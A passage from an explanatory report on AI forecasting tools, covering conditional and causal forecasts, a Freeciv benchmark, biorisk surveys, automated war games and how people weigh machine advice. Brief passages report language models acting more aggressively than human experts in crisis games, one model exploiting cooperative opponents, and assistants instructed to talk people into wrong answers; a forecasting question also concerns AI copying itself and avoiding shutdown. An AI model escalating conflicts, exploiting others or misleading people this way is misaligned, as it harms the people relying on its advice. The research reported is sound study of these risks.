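All five models underestimated the largest changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. Any well-calibrated forecaster with incomplete information would show the same pattern, because the largest effects are partly surprises, so the pattern does not by itself show the systematic bias that Bansal and colleagues infer. In a graph of predictions against outcomes, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49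 would have a slope of 0.49, while Opus 5.5 had a slope of 0.61. When it predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.49/0.61 = 0.8, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too large.

The same arithmetic can make lists of failed technology forecasts misleading. If a list includes only breakthroughs that happened, even good forecasters will appear to have underestimated how likely they were. The 2022 tournament mostly avoids this problem because the institute scored every question that resolved.

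*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of AI experiments and gave language models lessons drawn from earlier ones. These lessons markedly improved the models' rankings of new experiments in the same setting, in some cases by more than switching to a different model or reasoning for longer would. A better language model may not make up for the missing records when a technology has no past experiments to learn from.

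*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, published in 2024 by Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues, reports the best-known comparable test in biology. Models and experts saw two versions of a paper's summary and had to choose the one with the real findings. The models were right about 81% of the time and the experts about 63%. Each model's choice was the version it rated as more probable text, so the models may have been recognising familiar patterns of results. That is useful for ordinary science but less so for predicting the unexpected finding that opens up a new technology.

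None of these tests covers forecasts of whether a drug, battery or weapon will work outside the laboratory, or by what date. The decisive experiments in those fields can take years, and companies and governments often do not publish the results. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier research found language models overestimate the size of experimental effects in social science, so a correction learned in one field could make forecasts less accurate in another.

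### Finding the technologies to ask about

A forecaster can only answer a question about a technology that somebody has noticed. In 2011 IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, began a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) to detect emerging technologies automatically. Its teams built software that searched scientific papers and patents for early signs of a growing field. Researchers at Columbia University, for example, used 3.8 million full articles to predict which technical terms would have an impact. The text of the articles was more informative than bibliographic records alone.

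IARPA also paid for SciCast, a forecasting market on science and technology that George Mason University ran until 2015. Participants could link questions, so a forecast about one invention automatically changed the forecasts for others that depended on it. People still had to think of the inventions and write the questions, which FUSE was meant to help with.

In 2020, Richard Klavans, Kevin Boyack and Dewey Murdick, who had managed FUSE, published *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*. They sorted the scientific literature into small clusters of related papers and predicted which clusters would grow exceptionally fast over the next three years. Across hundreds of thousands of forecasts, their method exceeded FUSE's accuracy targets in six of nine major fields. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has since put similar growth forecasts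 into a public tool called the Map of Science.

Unlike most technology forecasts, these resolve automatically and in large numbers. But they predict growth in the number of papers. A cluster of papers may grow because its topic has become fashionable, and finding the cluster doesn't show whether the technology will work or whom it would threaten. A language model could read the papers in a fast-growing cluster and write precise questions about them for a forecasting tool. A fair test of that combination would have to score the questions the model failed to ask as well as those it asked.

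Publication counts can also be misleading for the most dangerous technologies. In 1940 American physicists began to withhold their papers on nuclear fission, so a program that looked for growth in publications would have detected a decline as work on the bomb approached. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably building a weapon.

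## Conditional, causal and scenario forecasts

Governments usually want to know whether a technology will arrive, what would follow if it did, and what they could change by banning, funding or copying it. With the submarine-tracking sensors, they might ask how likely a rival is to build more land-based missiles if the sensors work, and how much an export ban would change that likelihood.

A conditional forecast estimates the probability of one event given that another happens. A causal forecast estimates how much an action would change the probability of an outcome. The two can differ greatly when a third factor, called a confounder, influences both the action and the outcome.

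Imagine a government that may restrict sales of long-range drones for fear of a terrorist attack. There is a 20% chance that an organised group is plotting one. If there is a plot, the government's spies usually notice signs of it, and the chance of restrictions is 80%. Otherwise it is 10%. An attack has a 50% chance if there is a plot and a 5% chance if there isn't, since somebody might act alone. The restrictions are useless, because anyone planning an attack can build a drone from parts. The eight possible combinations have these probabilities:

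| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plot, restrictions | 8% | 8% |
| Plot, no restrictions | 2% | 2% |
| No plot, restrictions | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| No plot, no restrictions | 3.6% | 68.4% |

The government imposes restrictions in 24% of cases, and an attack happens in 35% of those (8.4%/24%). Without restrictions, an attack happens in 7% of cases (5.6%/76%). A tool that gave these two probabilities would be making perfect conditional forecasts. An official who read them as causal would conclude that restrictions make an attack about five times as likely.

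To find the causal effect, the official has to compare cases that differ only in the restrictions. If there is a plot, the chance of an attack is 50% with or without them, and if there isn't, it is 5% either way. Weighting these by how common plots are gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14% in both cases, so the effect is zero. In general, if z stands for the possible states of the confounder:

P(outcome if we act) = Σ P(z) × P(outcome | action, z)

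FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a case in which a staff member asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage, with and without a law passed by the end of 2026 to pause the training of advanced AI in the United States. The model gave 62% with the law and 8% without it. Its written reasoning was that Congress was very unlikely to pass such a law (a 1.5% chance) unless some shock forced it to, and that the same shock would probably involve heavy damage. This is reasonable as a conditional forecast, but it provides no evidence that a pause would be dangerous.

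### How well the tools handle "if"

Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch all offer conditional forecasts, but there is little evidence about their accuracy. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The errors seemed to come from misunderstanding what a conditional question means. The blog gives no scores, so the size of the gap is unclear.

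The institute's researchers told him that they expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person. They hoped to have results from a new benchmark within a few months. Until then, the tools' good results on ordinary short-term questions can't be assumed to carry over to conditional ones.

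Live questions are a slow way to test conditional forecasts. A forecast of what would happen after a pause can be scored only if there is a pause. If 1,000 questions each have a condition with a 1.5% chance of being met, only about 15 would test the more interesting half of the forecast, which is what happens when the condition is met.

FutureSearch's product handles conditional and causal questions separately. When the user only observes the condition, FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommends a conditional forecast, which considers the worlds with and without the condition together so that the two answers are consistent. When the user controls the condition, a separate "decision" function forecasts the outcome under each option. Its default instructions, described in *Decision*, tell the model to reason about what the choice would cause, including other people's reactions,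 and to ignore what the choice would reveal about the world.

FutureSearch says the method works when a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the background, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. A donor choosing between grants of $0, $300,000 and $2 million meets all four conditions. A legislature considering a pause on AI training meets few of them, and FutureSearch says it has not solved that case. It judges the method to be about as good as a great human adviser, based on reading the tool's reasoning, but reports no test of whether the predicted effects were right.

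### Building a causal forecast from conditional ones

The institute's researchers described a more general method to Astral Codex Ten. A tool could make conditional forecasts for every combination of the relevant background facts, then compare the combinations that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations for each possible action, which is far too many for human forecasters, but an AI tool could cover them at some extra cost. At least one company already does something similar, although Alexander found no studies of how well it works.

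In the drone example, the method gives the right answer if the tool includes the plot among its background facts. But only the spies know about the plot. If the tool leaves it out, the false 28-point effect will remain no matter how many irrelevant facts the tool adds.

A rough public sign of the plot would help only a little. Suppose newspapers report unusual arrests in 70% of cases with a plot and 10% of cases without one. Splitting the forecasts by whether such reports appear, and weighting them as before, gives a 28% chance of an attack with restrictions and 8% without. The restrictions still appear to raise the risk by 20 points, even though they have no effect.

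Adding more variables can also make the answer worse. If restrictions prevented attacks by reducing the number of drones in private hands, a tool that compared only cases with the same number of drones would miss the benefit. Someone therefore has to decide which facts come before the action and which result from it. For a technology nobody has used yet, this may be as hard as answering the original question.

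There is some direct evidence that AI tools can forecast accurately without understanding cause and effect, though it comes from models that predict series of numbers and can't answer questions in words. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) tested how well such models predict the effect of a price change on shop sales. When shops had set their prices in response to demand, more data improved the models' sales forecasts but not their estimates of a price change's effect. The extra data improved both only when prices did not depend on demand. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026), a preregistered test, recommends that any tool offering what-if forecasts report how much confounding distorts them on the user's own data.

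### Replaying a game with one change

Unlike a real decade, a computer game can be run more than once. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which several civilisations compete by founding cities, developing technology and fighting wars. The computer plays every side up to turn 60. A forecaster then reads a report of about 300 lines, with maps, and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The game then continues, and every question resolves immediately.

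To answer a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy run. They have tried switching a civilisation's government to a republic and, separately, adding 500 gold to its treasury. That is a large sum, since the richest civilisation in their sample report had 455.

Nine language models forecast the altered games with and without being told about the change. All nine were more accurate on average when they were told, for both changes. The researchers also tested whether the word "if" alone would affect the forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the real switch to a republic.

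A score of 0.360 is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The model clearly responded to the content of the condition, but it forecast the altered game poorly. Perhaps the switch changed the game so much that forecasts ignoring it would have been even worse, which would make this result consistent with the average gains. Lee and colleagues call these results demonstrations, too small to be a full test of causal forecasting.

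A gain in accuracy also doesn't show that a model estimated the size of an effect correctly. To check that, researchers need to know the true effect, which they can't measure from a single run of each version because luck also affects the outcomes. If a change raises the chance of an event from 40% to 50%, measuring that difference to within five points takes about 750 runs of each version. Lee and colleagues suggest repeated runs as a next step. They also plan to sample many unaltered games so that they can score ordinary conditional forecasts and compare them with causal ones.

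Alexander suggests that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal accuracy may be similar in Freeciv and in the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast. So far, the evidence covers only ordinary forecasts. Across 30 models, rankings in Freeciv correlated at 0.43 with rankings on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The game's civilisations follow fixed rules, whereas a rival government may change its strategy in response to what the other side does.

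Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used the same game in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asking models for a range of possible values instead of a yes-or-no probability. Thirty turns ahead, the models that did best on general AI tests also gave the best forecasts. At 210 turns, they tended to give worse forecasts than weaker models because they were better at spotting rapid growth and projected it too far. A war or a collapse often ended the growth, leaving the top of their range much too high.

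To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health measure stopped them. More capable models again did worse, but they did better when growth before the fall was linear. The problem also appeared in real data on measles, Covid, house prices and hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, but its central estimate still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

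Yes-or-no questions about the same games didn't reveal the problem, because the Brier score doesn't measure how far a value lands beyond a threshold. In most of these tests the models had little more than a series of numbers, so a tool that searched for background might do better. Still, the result is another reason not to correct underestimates of the pace of AI progress by having a tool give more weight to recent growth.

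### A worked case: language models and biological risk

The most detailed conditional forecasts about a dangerous new technology come from human forecasters. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters how likely people were to deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also asked how those estimates would change if language models could do certain things, and if companies and governments took precautions.

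| Situation | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most respondents thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. When the researchers ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

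If a forecaster puts the overall risk at 0.3%, and the risk if AI passes the test at 1.5%, their forecasts are consistent only if they give the AI at most a 20% chance of passing. At 20%, the case where AI passes already accounts for the full 0.3% (0.2 × 1.5%). Once the AI has passed, they should raise their overall estimate to 1.5%, unless other evidence suggests a lower risk.

A later survey suggests that people did not think this way. Around the second half of 2025, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a slightly broader question, which also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues again report a median of 0.3% in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, although the AI had passed the virology test months earlier.

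The respondents were different, and some may not have heard about o3. Confounding is another possible explanation. Experts who imagined AI beating virologists may have assumed that AI would also have become much better at everything else an attacker needs. The test result came early, without those other improvements, so it was less alarming. The original 1.5% may have been a sensible conditional forecast but a poor estimate of how much danger the ability itself adds.

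The forecast for safeguards has the same ambiguity. If safeguards cause the whole fall in risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, they would save at least 850 lives a year on average, counting only 100,000 deaths per epidemic. But in a world where major economies have agreed to screen DNA orders, people may also be taking other precautions, which could explain part of the fall.

Some causal forecasts can be scored without waiting for a disaster. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The same 77 forecasters predicted how many would complete all three core tasks in eight weeks:

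| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters had greatly underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test, but they overestimated how many novices would succeed with its help. Only about five novices succeeded in one group and four in the other, so AI may still have doubled the success rate, roughly as forecasters expected. But the 27% success rate they forecast for novices using AI was far too high for the models of mid-2025.

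Random assignment removed the confounding, since nothing about the novices determined who got the AI. However, the trial measured only one step towards an epidemic. After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell to 0.2%. They said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a later trial found that AI had raised laboratory success from 5% to 25%, so they expected the risk to rise by a smaller factor than the success rate.

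*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* used a simple model with historical cases and expert estimates. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make viruses as complex as influenza, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. That increase would add about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. The sixfold rise in probability is similar to the fivefold increase Williams and colleagues found, but both estimates depend heavily on expert opinion, and there is no outcome to check either against.

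### Finding early questions about a distant risk

The virology test was useful because someone had linked it to the risk before the result came in. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find such links systematically. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk about whether AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. Each person named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear resolution rules and arranged them in trees that branch on whether each event happens.

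A good early question must have a reasonable chance of changing the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. One warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030, and the estimate would rise to 30% if it appeared and fall to 5% if it didn't. A more dramatic sign would raise the estimate to 60%, but has only a 1% chance of appearing.

One way to compare them is by how much each answer would be expected to improve the Brier score of the long-term forecast. For the common sign:

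0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.010

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would improve the expected score by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the common sign provides about 11% of that improvement. The dramatic sign provides less than 3%, because it will almost certainly not appear and its absence would change the forecast little.

McCaslin and colleagues had eight superforecasters rate 13 of their new questions and ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the new questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. One of the new questions is whether AI systems in some country will, for example, freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or prevent at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election.

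That question provided 3.6% of the maximum possible information. The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, provided 6.3%, and the best popular question provided 0.3%. Even a good early question therefore leaves most of the uncertainty about extinction unresolved, and mass deaths would be a late warning. The superforecasters, who were sceptical of the risk, tended to value questions about such visible harms, while the experts put more weight on questions about what AI could do and whether developers could control it.

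These scores measure how much people expect to change their minds. Nobody has checked whether they will, and the biological surveys give reason to doubt it. A person can also change their forecast sharply because of an event unrelated to the risk. The method took a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews and 75 questions to write, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models to reduce that work. A tool could produce and rate thousands of candidate questions, but its ratings would also be conditional forecasts, with the same weakness the Forecasting Research Institute found.

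### Automated scenarios and war games

A probability doesn't explain how a crisis might unfold. Forethought's design for automated scenario planning starts from a user's description of a situation and a possible action. The system then:

1. fills in missing details, or asks the user to choose them;
2. identifies the main governments, companies and other forces, and researches each one;
3. has language models play the people making decisions, one period at a time;
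4. uses another model, the "game master", to judge what happens as a result;
5. repeats the whole story hundreds of times and looks for patterns.

Repeating a simulation many times can make the result look much more precise than it is. If a crisis lasts ten rounds and has a 5% chance of turning into war in each round, the overall chance of war is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the game master uses 10% per round instead, about 65% of runs will end in war. With 1,000 runs, that estimate has a sampling error of about three percentage points, but it is about 25 points too high.

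The models playing the decision-makers can introduce errors too. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts. The experts played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the models then simulated such teams in the same crisis. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models in that experiment were significantly more aggressive than the people, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

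The results also depended on which model the researchers used and whether it decided for the team directly or first wrote out a discussion between the players. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the simulated teams' actions. This is a serious defect in a tool for anticipating strategic consequences, because planners often want to know how a cautious leader would react compared with a reckless one.

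The models tested in 2024 are now old, but newer ones still seem to have distinct habits. *AI Arms and Influence* describes a study of nearly 32,000 decisions in simpler strategic games. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them, and Anthropic's was more flexible. The paper found very similar differences when later models controlled simulated nuclear powers. A planner who simulates a crisis with only one model may therefore get results that reflect that model's habits more than the crisis itself.

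Comparing several models would expose some of this, although they could all share a bias. Human players aren't a perfect standard either, and a model that copied them exactly would also copy their mistakes. An expert in a war game risks nothing, and nobody knows how closely such games match what leaders do in a real crisis.

Past events provide a more direct check. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions WarAgent, a system that used language models to replay conflicts including both world wars. The models' training data certainly covered how those wars started and ended, so a realistic replay is weak evidence that the models could anticipate a new war. In *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, Wen and Gui tested their system WorldFork on 24 past cases, masked to make them harder to recognise. WorldFork splits an event into branching timelines and records how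 much probability each branch carries, including branches that never reach a clear outcome. An auditor can then find the step where a forecast went wrong, but 24 cases are too few to establish whether the probabilities are accurate.

Simulated games can still help researchers develop theories. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) had language models play a repeated game about mutual fear between states. The researchers varied conditions such as whether players could communicate, and recorded the players' messages and private reasoning. They recommend the method as an inexpensive way to explore ideas, but say it can't replace history, formal theory, experiments with people or surveys of experts.

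Forethought likewise expects early versions to be most useful for widening the range of possibilities that planners consider. A scenario can do that even if its probability is unknown. For example, planners might see from one that an export ban could push a rival to develop its own sensors. They can then turn that step into a precise question and get a separate forecast. But if a vivid story recurs in 400 of 1,000 runs, planners may mistake that frequency for a 40% probability.

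### Questions nobody has asked

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, tested whether language models could help identify dangers that nobody has thought to ask about. They chose four uses of AI, ranging from ordinary chatbot companions to an imagined app for arranging one's own death. The models played people with different perspectives and filled in a "futures wheel", which starts with a technology's direct effects, adds the consequences of those effects, and then considers how they might spread through society. In one example, families start talking every day to a bot that imitates a dead relative, then sue one another over its misuse, and eventually the cases overload the courts.

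Thirty runs for each use produced 86 to 110 consequences, which the researchers reduced to 27 to 47 distinct risks. They also had 42 experts and 42 members of the public fill in the wheel, some with help from AI. People found 13 to 33 risks per use, and fewer of those risks concerned society as a whole. Other experts rated the risks found by experts as more likely than those found by the models. A long list therefore includes some risks that probably won't happen, and someone still has to choose which ones to forecast.

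Seven leaders in relevant fields reviewed 85 of the models' risks for the three less established uses and added 19 that the models had missed. Running the same models another thirty times might not have found these, because every run draws on similar training and can miss the same risks. Fröhling and colleagues recommend having AI produce a broad first list, which experts and ordinary users then correct and extend.

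Their study measured what experts thought of the risks, not whether the risks came true. For a stricter test, researchers could give a model with a 1999 training cutoff a plain description of social media or consumer drones and ask it to list the problems they might cause. They could then count how many of the problems that later appeared were on the list. They would have to limit the list's length, since a long enough list would include almost everything.

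## Whether shared forecasts bring opposing sides together

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hoped trusted AI forecasting tools would align the expectations of different parties. A direct test would be to show both sides of a real dispute the same AI forecast and measure whether their estimates moved closer together. In the closest experiments, people with opposite views debated the same forecasts for weeks, or researchers measured how much weight people give to a machine's advice. In two older negotiations, opposing governments accepted a computer model.

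### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether good arguments would change minds. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They first forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in teams that combined the two. In the last stage, each team read another team's reasoning.

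The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts of human extinction, so it gave prizes for accurate short-term forecasts and persuasive explanations. It also rewarded participants for predicting what others would say about the long-term risks.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director says the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20% and 9%.

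Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. If the two groups had trusted each other's judgement equally, they might have settled on an extinction probability of about 2.5%, halfway between their forecasts of 1% and 6% on a log-odds scale.

Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when results will come too late to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. That pattern alone is weak evidence of bias, since someone can sincerely believe that the danger is decades away. But the same people also overestimated how worried the other participants were about the long-term risk. That mistake is harder to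 excuse because they could have asked them.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and a single subject, the risk from AI. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, and asked them to find the questions behind their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

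| Median forecast | Worried group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

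Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments. The institute also chose people for their strong views, and people with extreme estimates often give milder ones when asked again, so even the fall from 25% to 20% may have had nothing to do with the debate.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The institute found that each side could summarise the other's case well. However, one reader noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris he saw no sign that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 hours had not.

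The institute had hoped to find questions resolving by 2030 that would bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median pair of opponents was 22.7 percentage points apart, and the answer to this question was expected to close that gap by 1.2 points, or about 5%.

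The skeptics gave this finding a chance of about 1%, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A hypothetical worried participant who thinks the finding is 80% likely would move from 25% to 26% if it occurred, and to 21% if it did not. If it occurred, the two people would still be 25 points apart, although the skeptic's estimate had risen tenfold. The gap would narrow, by about four points, only if the finding did not occur.

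Measuring the gap in percentage points can hide agreement about what to do. If a precaution is worth paying for whenever the risk is above 0.5%, these two people would disagree about whether to buy it before the finding and agree afterwards, even though their estimates would still be 25 points apart. A tool that helps opponents find such thresholds might do more good than one designed to make their estimates match.

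The forecasts for the next 1,000 years also suggest that the two groups disagreed much more about when AI would become dangerous than about whether it would. Opponents who know this can at least discuss precautions that take decades to prepare.

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. If people are influenced by their colleagues, a forecast that persuades a few respected members of a group could also persuade the rest. Someone who is persuaded alone may return to their earlier view.

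Scientists who design experiments with their opponents have the advantage of getting results within a few years. Even so, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed said such a project had shifted beliefs, and 24% said it had not. About 41% said it was complicated, often because the experiments had shown when each theory holds.

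### How much weight people give to a machine

In these projects the arguments came from opponents, whom people have reason to resist. People might resist an outside tool less. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played city managers and forecast things like the number of applications for a grant. Each player made a forecast, saw advice, and then made a final forecast.

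In their final forecasts, players gave an average weight of 0.65 to advice labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, and 0.55 each to advice labelled as coming from a personal AI assistant and from a human expert. The margins of error are wide enough that the three sources may have been equally influential. When players received advice from both AI sources at once, they kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast.

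People therefore tend to average a machine's forecast with their own, which may bring two sides close enough to make a deal. If their estimates start d apart and each side gives weight w to the same forecast, their new estimates are (1 − w) × d apart. In the earlier example, two states could settle only if their estimates of A's chance of winning were within 0.2 of each other, and they began at 0.7 and 0.4. If both give a shared forecast a weight of 0.55, the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.135, and any weight of at least a third would make a deal possible.

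But both sides have to use the tool. If it forecasts 0.55 and only A uses it, A moves to about 0.62 while B stays at 0.4, and the gap is still slightly too wide. Some of Liu and Sinchaisri's players didn't look at advice that took any effort to get. When players had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see the personal assistant's forecast, they got it in only 51% of rounds. Across ten rounds with codes of various lengths, 20 of the 69 players never got it.

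An adviser who wants a particular outcome can also cancel out the effect of a tool whose answer is predictable. Say a general wants the president to believe that the chance of victory is 70%, and knows that the president will average the general's estimate with a public tool's 55%. The general can say 85%. Liu and Sinchaisri show mathematically that this strategy works perfectly when the adviser knows whether the leader will consult the tool. If the adviser has to guess, some error remains. For example, a president who skipped the tool would believe the general's 85%.

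#### Whether a good record helps

A record of good advice increases reliance if people can see the results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 tricky questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Participants then discussed five of their answers with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the early conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one.

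When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a previously helpful assistant 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Trust began high and fell when people saw mistakes, so a good record mostly preserved people's initial trust.

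Long-range forecasts provide almost no feedback of this kind. A published track record could substitute for it, and Jones and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which people relied more on systems that researchers described as more accurate. But those experiments used simple advice, and a description of a system's accuracy can persuade people whether or not it applies to the question they face. In the new study, assistants that had been right four times could then talk people out of a correct answer. Two governments that came to trust a tool through its election forecasts might be just as easily misled when it made a mistake about a weapon.

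People are also poor at choosing when to overrule a machine. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected correct AI advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. The paper's figures imply that the advice was right about three-quarters of the time, so people rejected roughly 28% of the good advice and 39% of the bad. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but would have done better by always accepting the advice.

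#### Who appears to be behind the forecast

People's response to a forecast can depend on its stated source as well as the number. Stradi and Verdickt (2024), in *Man vs. Machine*, showed American investors the same forecast that the S&P 500 share index would return 5% over the next year. Some read that it came from Goldman Sachs analysts, and others read that the analysts had used advanced AI tools. Investors changed their expectations less when they read that AI was involved, because they found the forecast less credible. Naming ChatGPT as the source did not help.

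Jones and colleagues found the opposite preference, with participants following AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. But the human advisers were ordinary participants, not a famous bank like Goldman Sachs, and an AI that can answer objections in conversation may persuade better than a single printed forecast. The makers of a forecasting tool evidently can't count on people having a fixed attitude towards machines.

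Suspicion of political bias more predictably makes an AI less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among participants who received no warning about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Others first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The warned participants also wrote more and argued harder.

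Any government could issue a similar warning about a tool built in a rival country, and could use far more than one screen of text. But the warning left most of ChatGPT's influence intact. Unlike the parties to a dispute over a new weapon, these participants were discussing economic questions on which experts largely agree, and they had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

Alexander expects rivals to end up with different tools. In Astral Codex Ten, he imagines governments forcing a bias on their own country's AI, or companies introducing one by accident. His remedy is a prediction market where the tools bet against each other, so nobody has to trust any single one. That could work for questions that resolve soon, but on a question about 2040, a biased tool could hold its position for years before losing any money, and a government could subsidize its bets.

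### A model of mines that did not exist

Opposing governments have accepted a common forecast before, on a technology with no track record. In the late 1970s, the United Nations conference on the law of the sea was trying to decide what companies should pay to mine metals from the deep ocean floor. Nobody had run a commercial mine there, so nobody knew how much a company could afford to pay.

In the Law of the Sea negotiations, India, speaking for many developing countries, wanted a fee of $60 million per site before mining began, while the United States wanted no advance fee. The two sides compromised after studying a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to LitCharts' *Law of the Sea Conference*, which follows the account in the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*.

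J. D. Nyhart and his colleagues at MIT had published the model in 1978. It combined estimates of costs, metal prices and production with a proposed system of fees to calculate the return a mining company would earn. An advance fee turned out to hurt that return far more than its size suggests, because for investors who require 15% a year, paying $60 million five years before the first sale costs as much as paying $121 million on the day of the sale.

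Each side learned something from the model that its own supporters would not have told it. India's representative learned that such a fee would make mining almost impossible. The American delegates, who had relied mainly on the mining companies for information, learned that a company could afford some fee.

The developing countries had good reason to distrust a model that came from an American university and had no past successes. But Quaker and Methodist groups arranged meetings where delegates could question the MIT team about its assumptions. A delegate who thought the metal prices were wrong could ask how different prices would change the results. It also helped that the results were inconvenient for American companies.

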